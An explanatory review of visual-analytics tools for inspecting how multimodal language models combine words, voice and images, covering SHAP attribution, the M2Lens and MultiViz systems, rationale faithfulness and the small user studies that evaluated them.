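# Visual analytics for how multimodal language models combine text, images and audio

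## Multimodal language models, their written reasons, and tools for inspecting them

A multimodal language model takes images, video or audio as input, along with text, and answers in text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a model that handles text, images and sound together is called omni-modal. Multimodal models caption videos, read scanned documents and operate computer screens, but their answers usually don't show which modality mattered. Researchers in visual analytics, a field that combines computed summaries with linked interactive charts, have built tools that show which evidence a model seems to have relied on, where text, picture and sound agreed or clashed, and what reasons the model wrote. Researchers have done much less work on whether these displays match what happened inside the model.

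Suppose a film reviewer looks into the camera, says "boring" and smiles, and a model has to judge whether the reviewer liked the film. The model might rely on the word alone, the tone of voice, the smile, or the mismatch between word and smile, which many people would read as sarcasm. It might also rely on something nobody had in mind, such as a one-star graphic in the corner of the frame. If the model answers "negative", nobody can tell from the answer which cue it used, because the word, a flat tone and the star graphic all lead to that answer.

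### How pictures and sound reach the language model

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it turns into vectors (lists of numbers). Pictures and sound have to take the same form. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, describe the usual design. A vision encoder divides the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. An audio encoder does the same with a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in a sound at each pitch over time. Small trained adapters then convert both sets of vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and everything enters as one sequence:

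$$E = [E_V, E_A, E_t]$$

Here $E_V$ holds the visual vectors, $E_A$ the audio vectors and $E_t$ the text vectors. Many models interleave the three instead of keeping them in separate blocks. In each layer, attention updates every vector with a weighted mix of itself and the vectors before it, so the vector for a slice of speech can include information from a patch that shows the speaker's mouth. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and it generates the answer one token at a time.

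The model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 512-by-512 image yields 1,024 patches, which a later step condenses. It turns sound into about 12.5 tokens per second. If the reviewer takes half a second to say "boring", the word fills roughly six tokens. The model in the Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces one audio vector per 160 milliseconds, or about three for the same word.

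According to *OmniEncoder* (2026), Gemini and Qwen2.5-Omni sample one or two video frames per second but process audio at 25 steps per second. A quick smile can fall between two frames and never enter the model, so inspecting the model will find no influence from it.

### Transcripts and raw sound

Some systems instead use a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a text-only language model reads the transcript. Only the text reaches the language model, so emotion, intonation and speaking rate cannot influence it, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out. For example, the model receives the same text whether a speaker says "boring" with a sneer or cheerfully.

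How much this loss matters depends on the task. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines an "acoustic surplus":

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

$Y$ is the correct label, $A$ is the audio, and $T$ is the transcript. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For sorting news stories by topic, the audio adds almost no information about the label beyond the transcript, because the words suffice. For recognising sarcasm or emotion, the voice can carry information that the transcript lacks.

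A model that receives raw sound may still make little use of it. Billa compared speech models with cascades that contained the same language model, so any difference had to come from how they handled sound. When the speech model Ultravox and its matching cascade both misjudged the topic of a news story, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. On a seven-way emotion task with dialogue from the television series *Friends*, three open-weight speech models scored between 30% and 44%, below the 52% of a cascade whose language model received only text. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored 52% on this task, though it beat the cascade at detecting sarcasm, 68% to 60%. These models are now old, and their successors may well do better. Still, for any model, an architecture diagram that shows audio reaching the language model is poor evidence that tone of voice affects the answer.

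### Rationales

Many models write a rationale, or free-text reasons, along with their answers. Rationales include chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before answering. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works, that such explanations can be unreliable and need checking.

For the smiling reviewer, a model might write, "The reviewer calls the film boring, and the smile looks polite." This reading is sensible, but a rationale is faithful only if it names what drove the answer. If the model would still have answered "negative" with the reviewer's face blacked out, the polite smile played no part in the answer. A rationale can also be unfaithful by omission, for example if the star graphic determined the answer and the model never mentioned it.

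Researchers call an explanation plausible when it fits how people understand the task, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse, even in measurement. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025), a systematic review of work on explaining multimodal models, classifies word-overlap scores such as BLEU as measures of faithfulness. BLEU is higher when a generated explanation shares more phrases with a reference text. When a person wrote the reference, a high score means that the model's reasons resemble a person's, which is much closer to plausibility. A rationale could match the reference word for word and have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

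### Charts that a person can question

In visual analytics, a program summarises thousands of cases, and a person notices something odd, forms a guess and looks closer. *ConceptViz* (2025) divides the work on language models into displays of internal representations and interactive exploration of a model's behaviour from outside, such as changing a prompt and comparing the responses. Some of this work also aims to help people calibrate how much to rely on a model, as *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026) describes it.

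One common chart is the Sankey diagram, in which bands run between stages and each band's width is proportional to the quantity it carries. For example, a model might process 1,000 clips of film reviewers. In 700, the reviewer's words and face agree, and the model gets 50 wrong. In the other 300 they clash, and it gets 120 wrong. A Sankey diagram would run one band from each group to "right" and another to "wrong", showing that 120 of the 170 errors come from the smaller group. The widths depend on the rule used to sort the clips into "agree" and "clash", so a different rule would produce a different diagram from the same model.

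Drill-down means moving from a summary of all cases to a chosen group and then to single cases. A user clicks the band of 120 errors, gets a list of clips, and opens the one with the smiling reviewer to see the frames, transcript and rationale side by side. The user may then suspect that the model relies on words and ignores faces. This hypothesis rests on only a few clips, and the interface makes it easy to collect more that fit it.

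*DECODE* (2026) observes that recent systems that start from a user's prompt or concept work well for targeted exploration but are poor at uncovering failures nobody suspects, especially when the automatically generated explanations they display are unreliable.

### Three materials for a display

Lee and colleagues sort interpretation methods by the stage of a model's work that they examine. Apart from methods that trace behaviour back to training data, this gives tools three kinds of data to chart: the model's answers when someone changes the input, its internal activity, and the reasons it writes.

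Changing the input is the most direct way to test what a model relies on. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, writes $x_{-m}$ for an input $x$ in which a neutral stand-in replaces modality $m$. If $f$ is the model's probability for "negative", then $f(x) - f(x_{-m})$ measures the effect of removing that modality. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the full clip, 0.3 without the sound and 0.9 without the picture. The smile in the picture then made no difference, given everything else in the clip. That qualification is needed because modalities can carry the same information. If an on-screen caption also reads "boring", removing either the sound or the caption may leave the probability at 0.9 because the other suffices, and a tool that removes one thing at a time would score both at zero. Lee and colleagues note that changed inputs can also be unnatural.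 A greyed-out face may affect a model's output because few greyed-out faces appeared in its training data.

A model's internal activity includes attention weights and the vectors in each layer. It can show steps that never appear in the output, but finding information inside a model does not establish that the model uses it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the style from the vectors inside each model. In the later layers of the audio encoders, the probe was right 82–85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers matched the style in 20%, 23% and 54% of cases. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma-4B answered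 "angry" for all seven deliveries, including the laughing one. A display built from the probe would show that the model's vectors contain information about tone of voice, and a user would wrongly conclude that its answers reliably reflect that information.

Attention weights can similarly be mistaken for an explanation of a model's answer. They measure how much of one vector flows into another, but a model may assign a high weight to an image region and still give the same answer when that region is masked, as Agarwal stresses.

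Written reasons are the easiest material to obtain and to read. They can describe things that a heatmap cannot show, such as sarcasm. But the same model generates them, so analysts need supporting evidence from one of the other two materials before treating them as an account of how the model works.

### Four questions to ask of any tool

Researchers have rarely run the checks needed to address these weaknesses. Kibria and colleagues found 81 evaluations of explanations in 52 studies published between January 2020 and January 2024. Of these evaluations, 47 were qualitative, often an author judging a few examples reasonable. Only three were quantitative studies with people. In one, crowd workers answered questions from machine-written summaries and ranked the summaries; in another, novices rated explanations from 1 to 5; and in the third, five people rated a dialogue system's answers. None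 of the three had participants predict what a model would do next, and none of the objective measures in the 52 studies quantified how modalities interact. In mid-2025, Lee and colleagues still described the presentation of interpretations to users as underexplored.

Four questions bring out what such evaluations do and do not establish:

1. Can people use the display?
2. Do they agree on what it shows?
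3. Can they predict the model from it?
4. Does changing the supposed cause change the answer?

People can use a display easily and still disagree about what it shows. Two analysts may both find the thick band of clips whose words, images or sound conflict, and open the one of the smiling reviewer. One may conclude that the model ignores faces, while the other concludes that it detected the smile and treated it as politeness. A satisfaction survey would show that both liked the interface, but not that they disagreed about the model.

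Agreement, in turn, may come from the users' shared expectations. Agarwal describes a model that receives a chest X-ray and a clinical note and reports pneumonia. One heatmap highlights the lungs and another highlights "cough" in the note. Doctors would readily agree that the model combined the X-ray and the note, because a doctor would do so. But the model may have used only the note, since the same heatmaps could appear either way. In that case, a doctor who trusted them would wrongly expect a clear X-ray to change the diagnosis.

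Successful prediction is stronger evidence, but people can predict a model well for the wrong reason. If a model is usually right, a person who ignores the display and works out the correct answer will predict the model's output most of the time. Cues are also often correlated. Most reviewers who say "boring" also sound bored, so a person who thinks the model follows the words and a person who thinks it follows the voice will make the same predictions on nearly every clip.

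Finding out whether a model listens to a video or infers the sounds from the picture takes a deliberate change to the input or the model. Selvakumar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni, whose captions for ordinary videos scored 60% for describing the sounds correctly. The model was inferring the sounds from the picture, as the researchers showed by blocking the route by which the caption could draw on the audio, which made the descriptions of sound no worse. Someone who wrongly assumed that the model was listening would still have predicted the original captions fairly well. When the researchers swapped in soundtracks that did not match the video, the score fell to 23%. Blocking the visual route in the deeper layers restored part of the lost accuracy, which is direct evidence that the model's use of the picture had been interfering with its use of the audio.

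A test of this kind needs a comparison, because almost any damage to an input or a network can change an answer. Kibria and colleagues describe a standard comparison in which researchers mask the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, which should sharply reduce performance, and then mask the lowest-ranked parts, which should leave performance steady. For the smiling reviewer, researchers would hide the mouth in one copy of the clip and an equally large piece of the background in another. If both changes flip the answer, the test shows only that the model is sensitive to missing patches.

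## M2Lens: separating the influence of words, voice and face

*M2Lens* (2021), by Wang, He and colleagues, introduced the sorting of a model's cases into dominance, complement and conflict. It is an interactive system for inspecting sentiment classifiers, which judge from a short video clip how positive or negative a speaker is. In dominance, one modality determines the answer. In complement, modalities push the answer in the same direction, and in conflict they push it in different directions. The classifiers predate multimodal language models and are much simpler, since they output a single number and write no rationale.

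The models M2Lens explains also take measurements as input instead of raw video. Separate programs first extract these from each clip, such as a vector for each word, the pitch of the voice and the movement of the brows. Because each measurement has a name, M2Lens can show a user that pitch mattered. A tool for a multimodal language model can usually only highlight part of an image or a stretch of audio, and the user has to work out what the model detected there.

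Wang and colleagues tried the system on CMU-MOSEI, a dataset that Zadeh, Liang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild*. It contains 23,453 spoken sentences, averaging about seven seconds each, from 3,228 YouTube videos of one person talking to the camera. Three crowd workers, trained with a five-minute video, rated the sentiment of each sentence from −3 (highly negative) to +3 (highly positive). Only 16.2% of the videos are reviews of any kind, though researchers often describe the clips as movie reviews. The rest range from debates to financial speeches. A model's error on this dataset is a disagreement with the crowd workers, who may have missed some sarcasm themselves.

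### Shapley values and SHAP

To explain a prediction, M2Lens needs a score for how far each measurement pushed it up or down. It uses attribution methods such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features and the winnings are the prediction. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes on arrival. That change depends on which features are already present, so the rule averages over every possible order of arrival:

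$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set of features added before feature $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's prediction using only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

Suppose a classifier scores the smiling film reviewer on the scale from −3 to +3, and only two features matter:

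| What the model knows | Predicted sentiment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The word "boring" | −1.5 |
| The smile | +1.0 |
| Both | −1.5 |

If "boring" comes first, it lowers the prediction by 1.5, and the smile then changes nothing. If the smile comes first, it raises the prediction by 1.0, and "boring" then lowers it by 2.5. Averaging the two orders gives "boring" a score of −2.0 and the smile a score of +0.5. The scores add up to −1.5, the difference between the actual prediction and the base value, which is the model's average prediction without any information about the clip.

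In this example, masking the smile would leave the prediction at −1.5, yet the smile gets a score of +0.5 because the score averages over several situations, including one where the model isn't given the word "boring". The advantage of averaging is that if an on-screen caption repeats "boring", the spoken word and the caption share the credit instead of both scoring zero.

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it would raise the model's output. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. Each symptom gets a Shapley value of +1, although removing either one from a patient who has both would raise the score from 2 to 5. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and one other, the answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. This is evidence that SHAP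 matches people's sense of fair credit, but it doesn't show that SHAP predicts how editing the input will change the output.

Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so SHAP represents an unknown feature by filling in values from other data and averaging the resulting predictions. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent, which may combine a furious voice with a delighted face from another clip. That input can be as unnatural as a greyed-out face. Each additional feature also doubles the number of subsets, which makes exact calculation impractical, so tools estimate the SHAP values from a sample.

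### How strong features can cancel

M2Lens adds up the scores of all the features in each modality to get one number each for language ($I_l$), audio ($I_a$) and vision ($I_v$). In this dataset, the three modalities are mostly the speaker's words, voice and face.

Suppose the reviewer says, "The acting is superb, but the plot is boring." The word "superb" scores +0.9 and "boring" −0.8, so language totals +0.1. If the voice scores +0.3 and the face +0.2, M2Lens will rank language as the least influential modality, although those two words moved the prediction more than anything else in the clip. The total correctly measures the net effect of the words, but it is a poor measure of how much the model used them.

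Adding up absolute values avoids this problem. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) do so in *MM-SHAP*, which measures how much models rely on images and on text. By their rule, language in the example would score 1.7 out of a total of 2.2, or 77%. They applied the method to six image-and-text models and found that some relied more on text and others more on the image. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) extends the same sum to audio language models by including the scores for every token of the generated answer.

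However, absolute values cannot distinguish complement from conflict, because a voice at +0.3 and a face at −0.3 look the same as two modalities at +0.3. Small sampling errors also tend to cancel in a signed sum but accumulate in an absolute one, fastest in the modality with the most features. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this imbalance by cutting each image into about as many patches as the text has tokens. A tool could show the signed and absolute totals side by side with almost no extra computation, since both come from the same Shapley values.

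### The rules for labelling a case

M2Lens labels each case from its three signed totals and three thresholds, in this order:

1. If any total is no larger in size than $Th_{sig}$, the case goes into a group called "others".
2. Otherwise, if one modality pushes in the same direction as the overall sum and accounts for at least a share $Th_{dom}$ of the combined size $\lVert I \rVert$, the label is dominance.
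3. Otherwise, if two modalities have opposite signs and the overall sum divided by $\lVert I \rVert$ is at most $Th_{confl}$, the label is conflict.
4. Otherwise, if two modalities have the same sign, the label is complement.

The table applies these rules to four invented cases, taking $\lVert I \rVert$ as the sum of the three sizes and using thresholds of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Words | Voice | Face | Label |
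|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | Dominance |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | Conflict |
| +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 | Complement |
| −0.9 | 0 | 0 | Others |

The labels are narrower than their names suggest. In the first case, the voice and face both oppose the words, but the program tests for dominance first, so it doesn't label the case as conflict. The last case is a very clear example of dominance, but it is labeled "others" because all three modalities must pass the first threshold. Every case that passes the first test and fails the next two is labeled complement, because two of any three nonzero numbers always have the same sign.

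The printed conflict rule also treats positive and negative cases differently. Reversing every sign in the third case changes the overall sum to −0.8, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the rule now classes this complement case as conflict. Wang and colleagues presumably meant to compare the absolute value of the sum with the threshold.

A search sets the three thresholds by maximising

$$\frac{1}{|L|^2}\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{dist}(L_i, L_j) - \bar{L}_{\text{others}}$$

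Here $L_i$ and $L_j$ are two of the four groups, and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance between their average influences. The last term is the average influence of the cases in "others". The search therefore favours groups that differ clearly from one another and keep the average influence in "others" low. The formula does not measure whether people would see a conflict in the clips labelled "conflict". The thresholds can also differ between models because they depend on each model's own scores, so a model with more "conflict" cases may not face more conflict.

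M2Lens defines a conflict as a clash between the effects of words, voice and face on the prediction. If the model ignores the reviewer's smile, M2Lens records no conflict between smile and word, even if the mismatch is obvious to a viewer. POEM, a later tool for multimodal language models, defines conflict differently, so counts from the two tools are not comparable.

### From the summary to a single video

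A user of M2Lens starts with a Summary View of all the clips, which has three layers arranged as a horizontal tree. The first layer shows the crowd workers' ratings and the model's errors. The second has a plot for each modality, with one dot per clip and the most influential modality first. The third shows the four groups, with the errors, predictions and modality scores of the clips in each.

If the user sees large errors in the conflict group and selects those clips, the Template View lists features that often occur together and strongly affect the predictions. It groups words by part of speech, sounds by properties such as pitch and loudness, and facial features by part of the face. For instance, a row might cover all adjectives and expand to show "good" as a frequent one. The user can sort the rows by error to decide where to look first.

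Selecting a row narrows the Projection View, a map that places clips with similar features close together. Facial measurements appear as small cartoon faces and acoustic ones as coloured wedges, over a background that can show where errors are concentrated. The user can then select a cluster and open its clips in the Instance View. This view shows the predicted and actual sentiment, a coloured bar for each modality and the transcript, with lines above and below the words showing changes in voice and face. Clicking a clip plays the video with boxes around the most important parts of the face.

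A user could discover cancellation in the Instance View, which shows the importance of individual words. But the user has to reach the clip first, and the summary groups it under a small total for language.

Wang and colleagues first designed the summary as a Sankey diagram. Bands ran from the ratings on the left, through the three modalities in the middle, to the types of interaction on the right. One expert wanted more detail at each node, such as which modalities dominated the predictions and how often. The researchers added charts to the nodes and then rearranged the diagram into the more compact tree. As in the Sankey diagram, the width of each link in the tree shows the importance of the node it leads to.

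That quantity doesn't suit a Sankey diagram well, because every clip has a score for words, voice and face at once. A band running through "voice" therefore doesn't represent a separate set of clips. The expert objected to missing detail, but the tree also makes readers less likely to interpret the bands as a flow of clips.

### Two models, two diagnoses

The first expert used M2Lens to examine the Multimodal Transformer, which Tsai, Bai and colleagues presented in *Multimodal Transformer for Unaligned Multimodal Language Sequences* (2019). The model has around 200,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Six modules each update the representation of one modality with information from another. For example, a module can update the representation of the word "disappointing" with information about a change in the speaker's face several seconds away. Further layers combine the results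 into a sentiment score.

The expert found that the model misread negations. M2Lens is well suited to finding such problems because its templates can group sentences that contain "not", but it is less suited to explaining them. SHAP scores each word separately, while the meaning of "not boring" depends on both words together. Suppose a model handles the phrase correctly, predicting −1.5 for "boring" alone, 0 for "not" alone and +0.5 for "not boring". The Shapley value of "boring" is still −0.5, while that of "not" is +1.0. A blue bar on "boring", which marks negative influence, therefore doesn't show that the model missed the negation. Showing that requires wrong predictions on negated sentences or, better, a test of whether deleting "not" changes the prediction as it should.

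The second diagnosis was of EF-LSTM, an older design that joins the features of all three modalities at each time step and feeds them into a single recurrent network. According to the case study, the model had learned almost nothing from the words and treated pitch as a sign of negative sentiment.

The finding about words fits poorly with published results. Tsai and colleagues report that EF-LSTM told positive from negative clips in CMU-MOSEI with 78.2% accuracy when the features were aligned word by word, and 76.1% when they were not. On the unaligned clips, models trained on only one kind of input reached 65.6% with voice, 66.4% with face and 77.4% with words. An EF-LSTM that ignored words would have to gain about ten points over the face-only model by combining voice and face, which seems unlikely.

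The copy of the model in the case study may have trained badly. Or it may have used the words, but their positive and negative scores cancelled within each clip, making language look unimportant in the summary. Blanking out the transcripts would help tell these explanations apart, because accuracy should hardly change if the model ignored the words. A researcher could check the claim about pitch by raising the pitch of a recording, leaving the words and face unchanged, and seeing whether the predicted sentiment fell.

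Both diagnoses are observations the experts made while exploring the system during interviews. Neither case study tested its diagnosis by editing clips or changing the model. SHAP does replace features, but it does this to calculate the scores, not to test the experts' conclusions. A separate test would check whether the model behaves as the expert concluded when given new inputs.

### Three experts and 25 minutes of computing

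The two experts who made these diagnoses research multimodal language analysis. Wang and colleagues also interviewed a third person, a senior software engineer with five years' experience of building applications that recognise emotion. The experts explored M2Lens for 50 minutes. It took about 20 minutes to learn, which is quick for a specialist tool with this many linked charts.

The interviews are reasonable evidence that specialists can use M2Lens to form hypotheses. Each case study follows one expert, so the evidence doesn't show whether two people would draw the same conclusion from the same model. The experts also did not have to predict the model's answers from the display, as participants did in the user studies of a later tool, MultiViz.

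Computing the explanations took about 25 minutes for 2,000 cases, or three quarters of a second each. At that rate, all of CMU-MOSEI would take nearly five hours, which is tolerable for a one-off analysis. The amount of computation grows quickly with larger inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p+1$ subsets to estimate the scores for $p$ tokens, so explaining one prediction for an image of 1,024 tokens would take 2,049 runs, and each run of a multimodal language model needs far more computation than a run of the Multimodal Transformer.

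### Signed scores for multimodal language models

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated runs in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*. Their method, MALT, explains one generated word at a time. It starts from the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and traces it backward through a single pass of the model over the finished caption. Holding the attention weights fixed, it divides the logit among the positions in the sequence from which the model read information:

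$$\ell = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E + \epsilon$$

The first four terms are signed contributions from video, audio, the prompt and the text generated so far. $C_K$ covers fixed biases in the network and anything before the first picture or sound, $E$ is the direct contribution of the vector at the position where the model predicts the word, and $\epsilon$ is a small numerical error. As in M2Lens, the video and audio terms are sums of signed numbers, so strong positive and negative contributions within each term can cancel out. The method assigns each contribution to the position the model read from, so information that originally came from a sound may be counted as text if it is held at a text position.

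The researchers checked these scores using captions that nine open-weight models wrote for 300 videos. They replaced the sound with silence or the picture with black frames, kept the caption fixed, and tested whether a positive contribution went with a fall in the logit. For video, the signs matched for 88–94% of words in six models and for 59–77% in the other three. For audio, agreement ranged from 43% to 91%.

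Some of the mismatches reveal a problem with ablation. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, replacing the sound with silence reduced the average audio contribution to words naming a sound's source, such as "baby", by 0.66. But the video contribution rose by 0.69, so the logit hardly changed, and ablation alone would have made the sound seem unimportant. In two versions of another model, MiniCPM-o, silence raised the average logit. Silence was evidently not a neutral substitute for missing sound in those two versions, which also had the lowest agreement.

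Cascone and colleagues also swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, so that each model saw one event and heard another. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event it heard, audio contributed an average of 5.90 to those words and video contributed 0.00. When it mentioned the event it saw, audio contributed 0.19 and video 8.32. Audio outweighed video for the heard event in all six models that mentioned it often enough to analyse, though in the newer MiniCPM-o, video still contributed 10.40 to those words, compared with 16.94 from audio.

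## MultiViz: whether people can predict a model from views of its workings

In *MULTIVIZ*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can guess a multimodal model's answer from charts of how the model works. The M2Lens experts were not asked to do this. The MultiViz tool also covers more than sentiment in video. The team applied it to eight models and six datasets, including photographs with questions, film posters with plot summaries, and hospital records. The models are older and simpler than today's multimodal language models. Most choose from a fixed list of answers, and none writes a rationale.

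### Four views of one answer

Suppose a model looks at a photograph of a pizza, answers a question about it and gets the answer wrong. MultiViz offers four kinds of chart:

1. Importance within each modality: heatmaps score each word of the question and each region of the photograph. The scores can come from SHAP, from gradients (how fast the output changes as an input value changes) or from LIME, which alters parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.
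2. Interactions across modalities: a second set of heatmaps links a word, such as "pizza", to the image regions that the model combines with it.
3. Internal features: these are the numbers in the model's second-to-last layer. For each feature, a local view highlights what raises it in this photograph and question, and a global view shows other examples that raise it most.
4. Final prediction: a small diagram shows the five features that count most towards an answer, with their weights.

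The weights in the diagram come from a separate linear model that Liang and colleagues fit to the features:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{2N}\lVert M\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Each row of $M$ holds the features of one of $N$ examples, $y$ holds the values to predict, and $\beta$ holds the weights. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most weights to exactly zero, so a person has only a few features to inspect.

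This goes wrong for rare answers. LXMERT, which answers questions about photographs, chooses from more than 3,000 answers. The fit sets every weight for the answer "abstract" to zero because doing so barely affects overall accuracy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the five "most important" features for "abstract" are then a random selection.

### From a word to a region of the image

The interaction charts rest on a definition from statistics. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a non-additive interaction in a model $f$ if no pair of functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ satisfies

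$$f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$$

For $f = x_1 + x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 1 adds 1 to the output whatever the value of $x_2$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1, and the derivative of that with respect to $x_2$ is 0. For $f = x_1x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 1 adds nothing when $x_2$ is 0 and adds 5 when $x_2$ is 5. The first derivative is now $x_2$, and differentiating again gives 1. This second result is the mixed second derivative, or second-order gradient, and MultiViz treats a non-zero value as a sign of interaction:

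$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\right)^2\right] > 0$$

A toy model, $f = 3wb + s$, shows how this picks out part of an image. Here $w$ stands for the word "birds", $b$ for a patch of the photograph that shows a bird, and $s$ for a patch of pavement. The derivative with respect to the word is $3b$. Differentiating that with respect to each patch gives 3 for the bird and 0 for the pavement, so the method highlights only the bird. An ordinary importance heatmap would highlight the pavement too, because $s$ also raises the output.

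In a real model, a word is a vector. MultiViz adds up the derivatives for all the vector's entries, differentiates the total with respect to every pixel or detected object, and highlights the largest results. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel in that total, much as positive and negative values do in the M2Lens scores. The calculation takes two or three seconds. MultiViz also includes an older method, DIME, which separates joint effects from single-modality effects by averaging over many inputs and can need 10,000 runs of the model.

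Liang and colleagues' claim that every interaction produces a non-zero second-order gradient holds only for smooth functions. With inputs of 0 or 1, $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the inputs clearly interact. But the function consists of two linear pieces, so its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line where they meet, where it doesn't exist. Neural networks often contain such pieces. For a model of hospital records, all the second-order gradients were zero, and the researchers concluded that its interactions were negligible. A network that processes each modality separately and joins the results with piecewise-linear layers would produce the same zeros however much it relied on combining them.

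The researchers checked the highlights against objects with known positions, using 52 phrases from questions about computer-generated scenes, each referring to one object. For MDETR, a model that answers 99.5% of such questions correctly, the most brightly highlighted object was the right one for 55.8% of the phrases, and the right one was among the top two for 80.7%. For an older model with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. The comparison assumes that MDETR must link each phrase to its object to answer so well, which is plausible but untested. On ordinary photographs the method did worse. It matched 44% of objects for the model ViLT and 35% for CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, while random matching got 34%.

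*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) later developed the idea for CLIP and tested it by ablation. Removing the image patches its method ranked highest lowered the match score faster than removing those chosen by rival methods. This is better evidence than a box in the right place because it shows that the model's output depends on the patches.

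### Guessing the model's answer

For the prediction test, Liang and colleagues took 15 people for each of three datasets and divided them into five groups of three. All had or were studying for a science or engineering degree and knew the basics of machine learning. The first group saw only the importance heatmaps, and each further group saw one more kind of chart than the group before. Each person judged 20 cases. On VQA 2.0, they picked from up to four options the answer LXMERT had given to a question about a photograph. On MM-IMDB, they picked from a list of ten the genre a model had assigned to a film. On CMU-MOSEI, they guessed whether the Multimodal Transformer, which an M2Lens expert had also examined, had classified a clip as positive or negative.

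| Charts shown | VQA 2.0 | MM-IMDB | CMU-MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 55.0% ± 0.0 | 50.0% ± 13.2 | 71.7% ± 17.6 |
| + interactions | 65.0% ± 5.0 | 53.7% ± 7.6 | 76.7% ± 10.4 |
| + local view of features | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 56.7% ± 7.6 | 78.3% ± 2.9 |
| + global view of features | 71.7% ± 15.3 | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 100% ± 0.0 |
| + prediction weights (full tool) | 81.7% ± 2.9 | 65.0% ± 5.0 | 100% ± 0.0 |

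The percentages aren't comparable across columns. Random guessing would get about 10% of the genres right but 50% of the sentiments, so 65.0% on MM-IMDB is further above chance than 71.7% on CMU-MOSEI.

Each group had only three people, and different groups saw different charts. If the spreads are standard deviations, we can work out some individual scores. On VQA 2.0, the three people with the full tool scored 80%, 80% and 85%, while the three who had everything except the prediction weights scored 55%, 75% and 85%. The top score was the same in both groups, and the ten-point gap between the averages comes mainly from the person who scored 55%. On CMU-MOSEI, one person who saw only the importance heatmaps scored 90%. Still, accuracy rose at nearly every step on all three datasets, which would be surprising if the charts were useless.

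Liang and colleagues also repeated the VQA 2.0 test of the full tool with 100 cases and got 80%. This makes it less likely that the original 20 cases were unusually easy, but it does little to address the small number of participants.

The global view seems to have helped most. Adding it raised accuracy by 10 points on VQA 2.0 and by almost 22 on CMU-MOSEI. Two other groups saw the prediction weights with only one view of the features. The group with the global view scored 71.7%, and the group with the local view scored 51.7%. The study provides little evidence about second-order gradients. The interaction charts for VQA 2.0 used DIME instead. The charts for the other two datasets did use second-order gradients, but adding those charts produced only about two or three more correct guesses out of 60.

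### What people could have guessed anyway

No group saw the photograph and question without charts. Such a group would have shown how many of the model's answers people can guess just by working out the right answer. Liang and colleagues write that people could predict the model whether it was right or wrong, but they report one score for both cases combined. The rise from 55.0% to 81.7% shows that more charts helped more than fewer charts, but not how much better either group did than people with no charts would have done.

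Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) made such a comparison in an earlier study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* They collected 28,000 responses from 280 crowd workers about another model that answers questions about photographs. In one task, workers had to pick the model's exact answer from its list of 1,000. Without help they were right 21.27% of the time, which is worse than always giving the model's most common answer to each question (31.43%). After 50 practice cases in which they saw the model's answer after each guess, they were right 51.11% of the time. Workers learned, for example, that the model answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" and that it was bad at counting.

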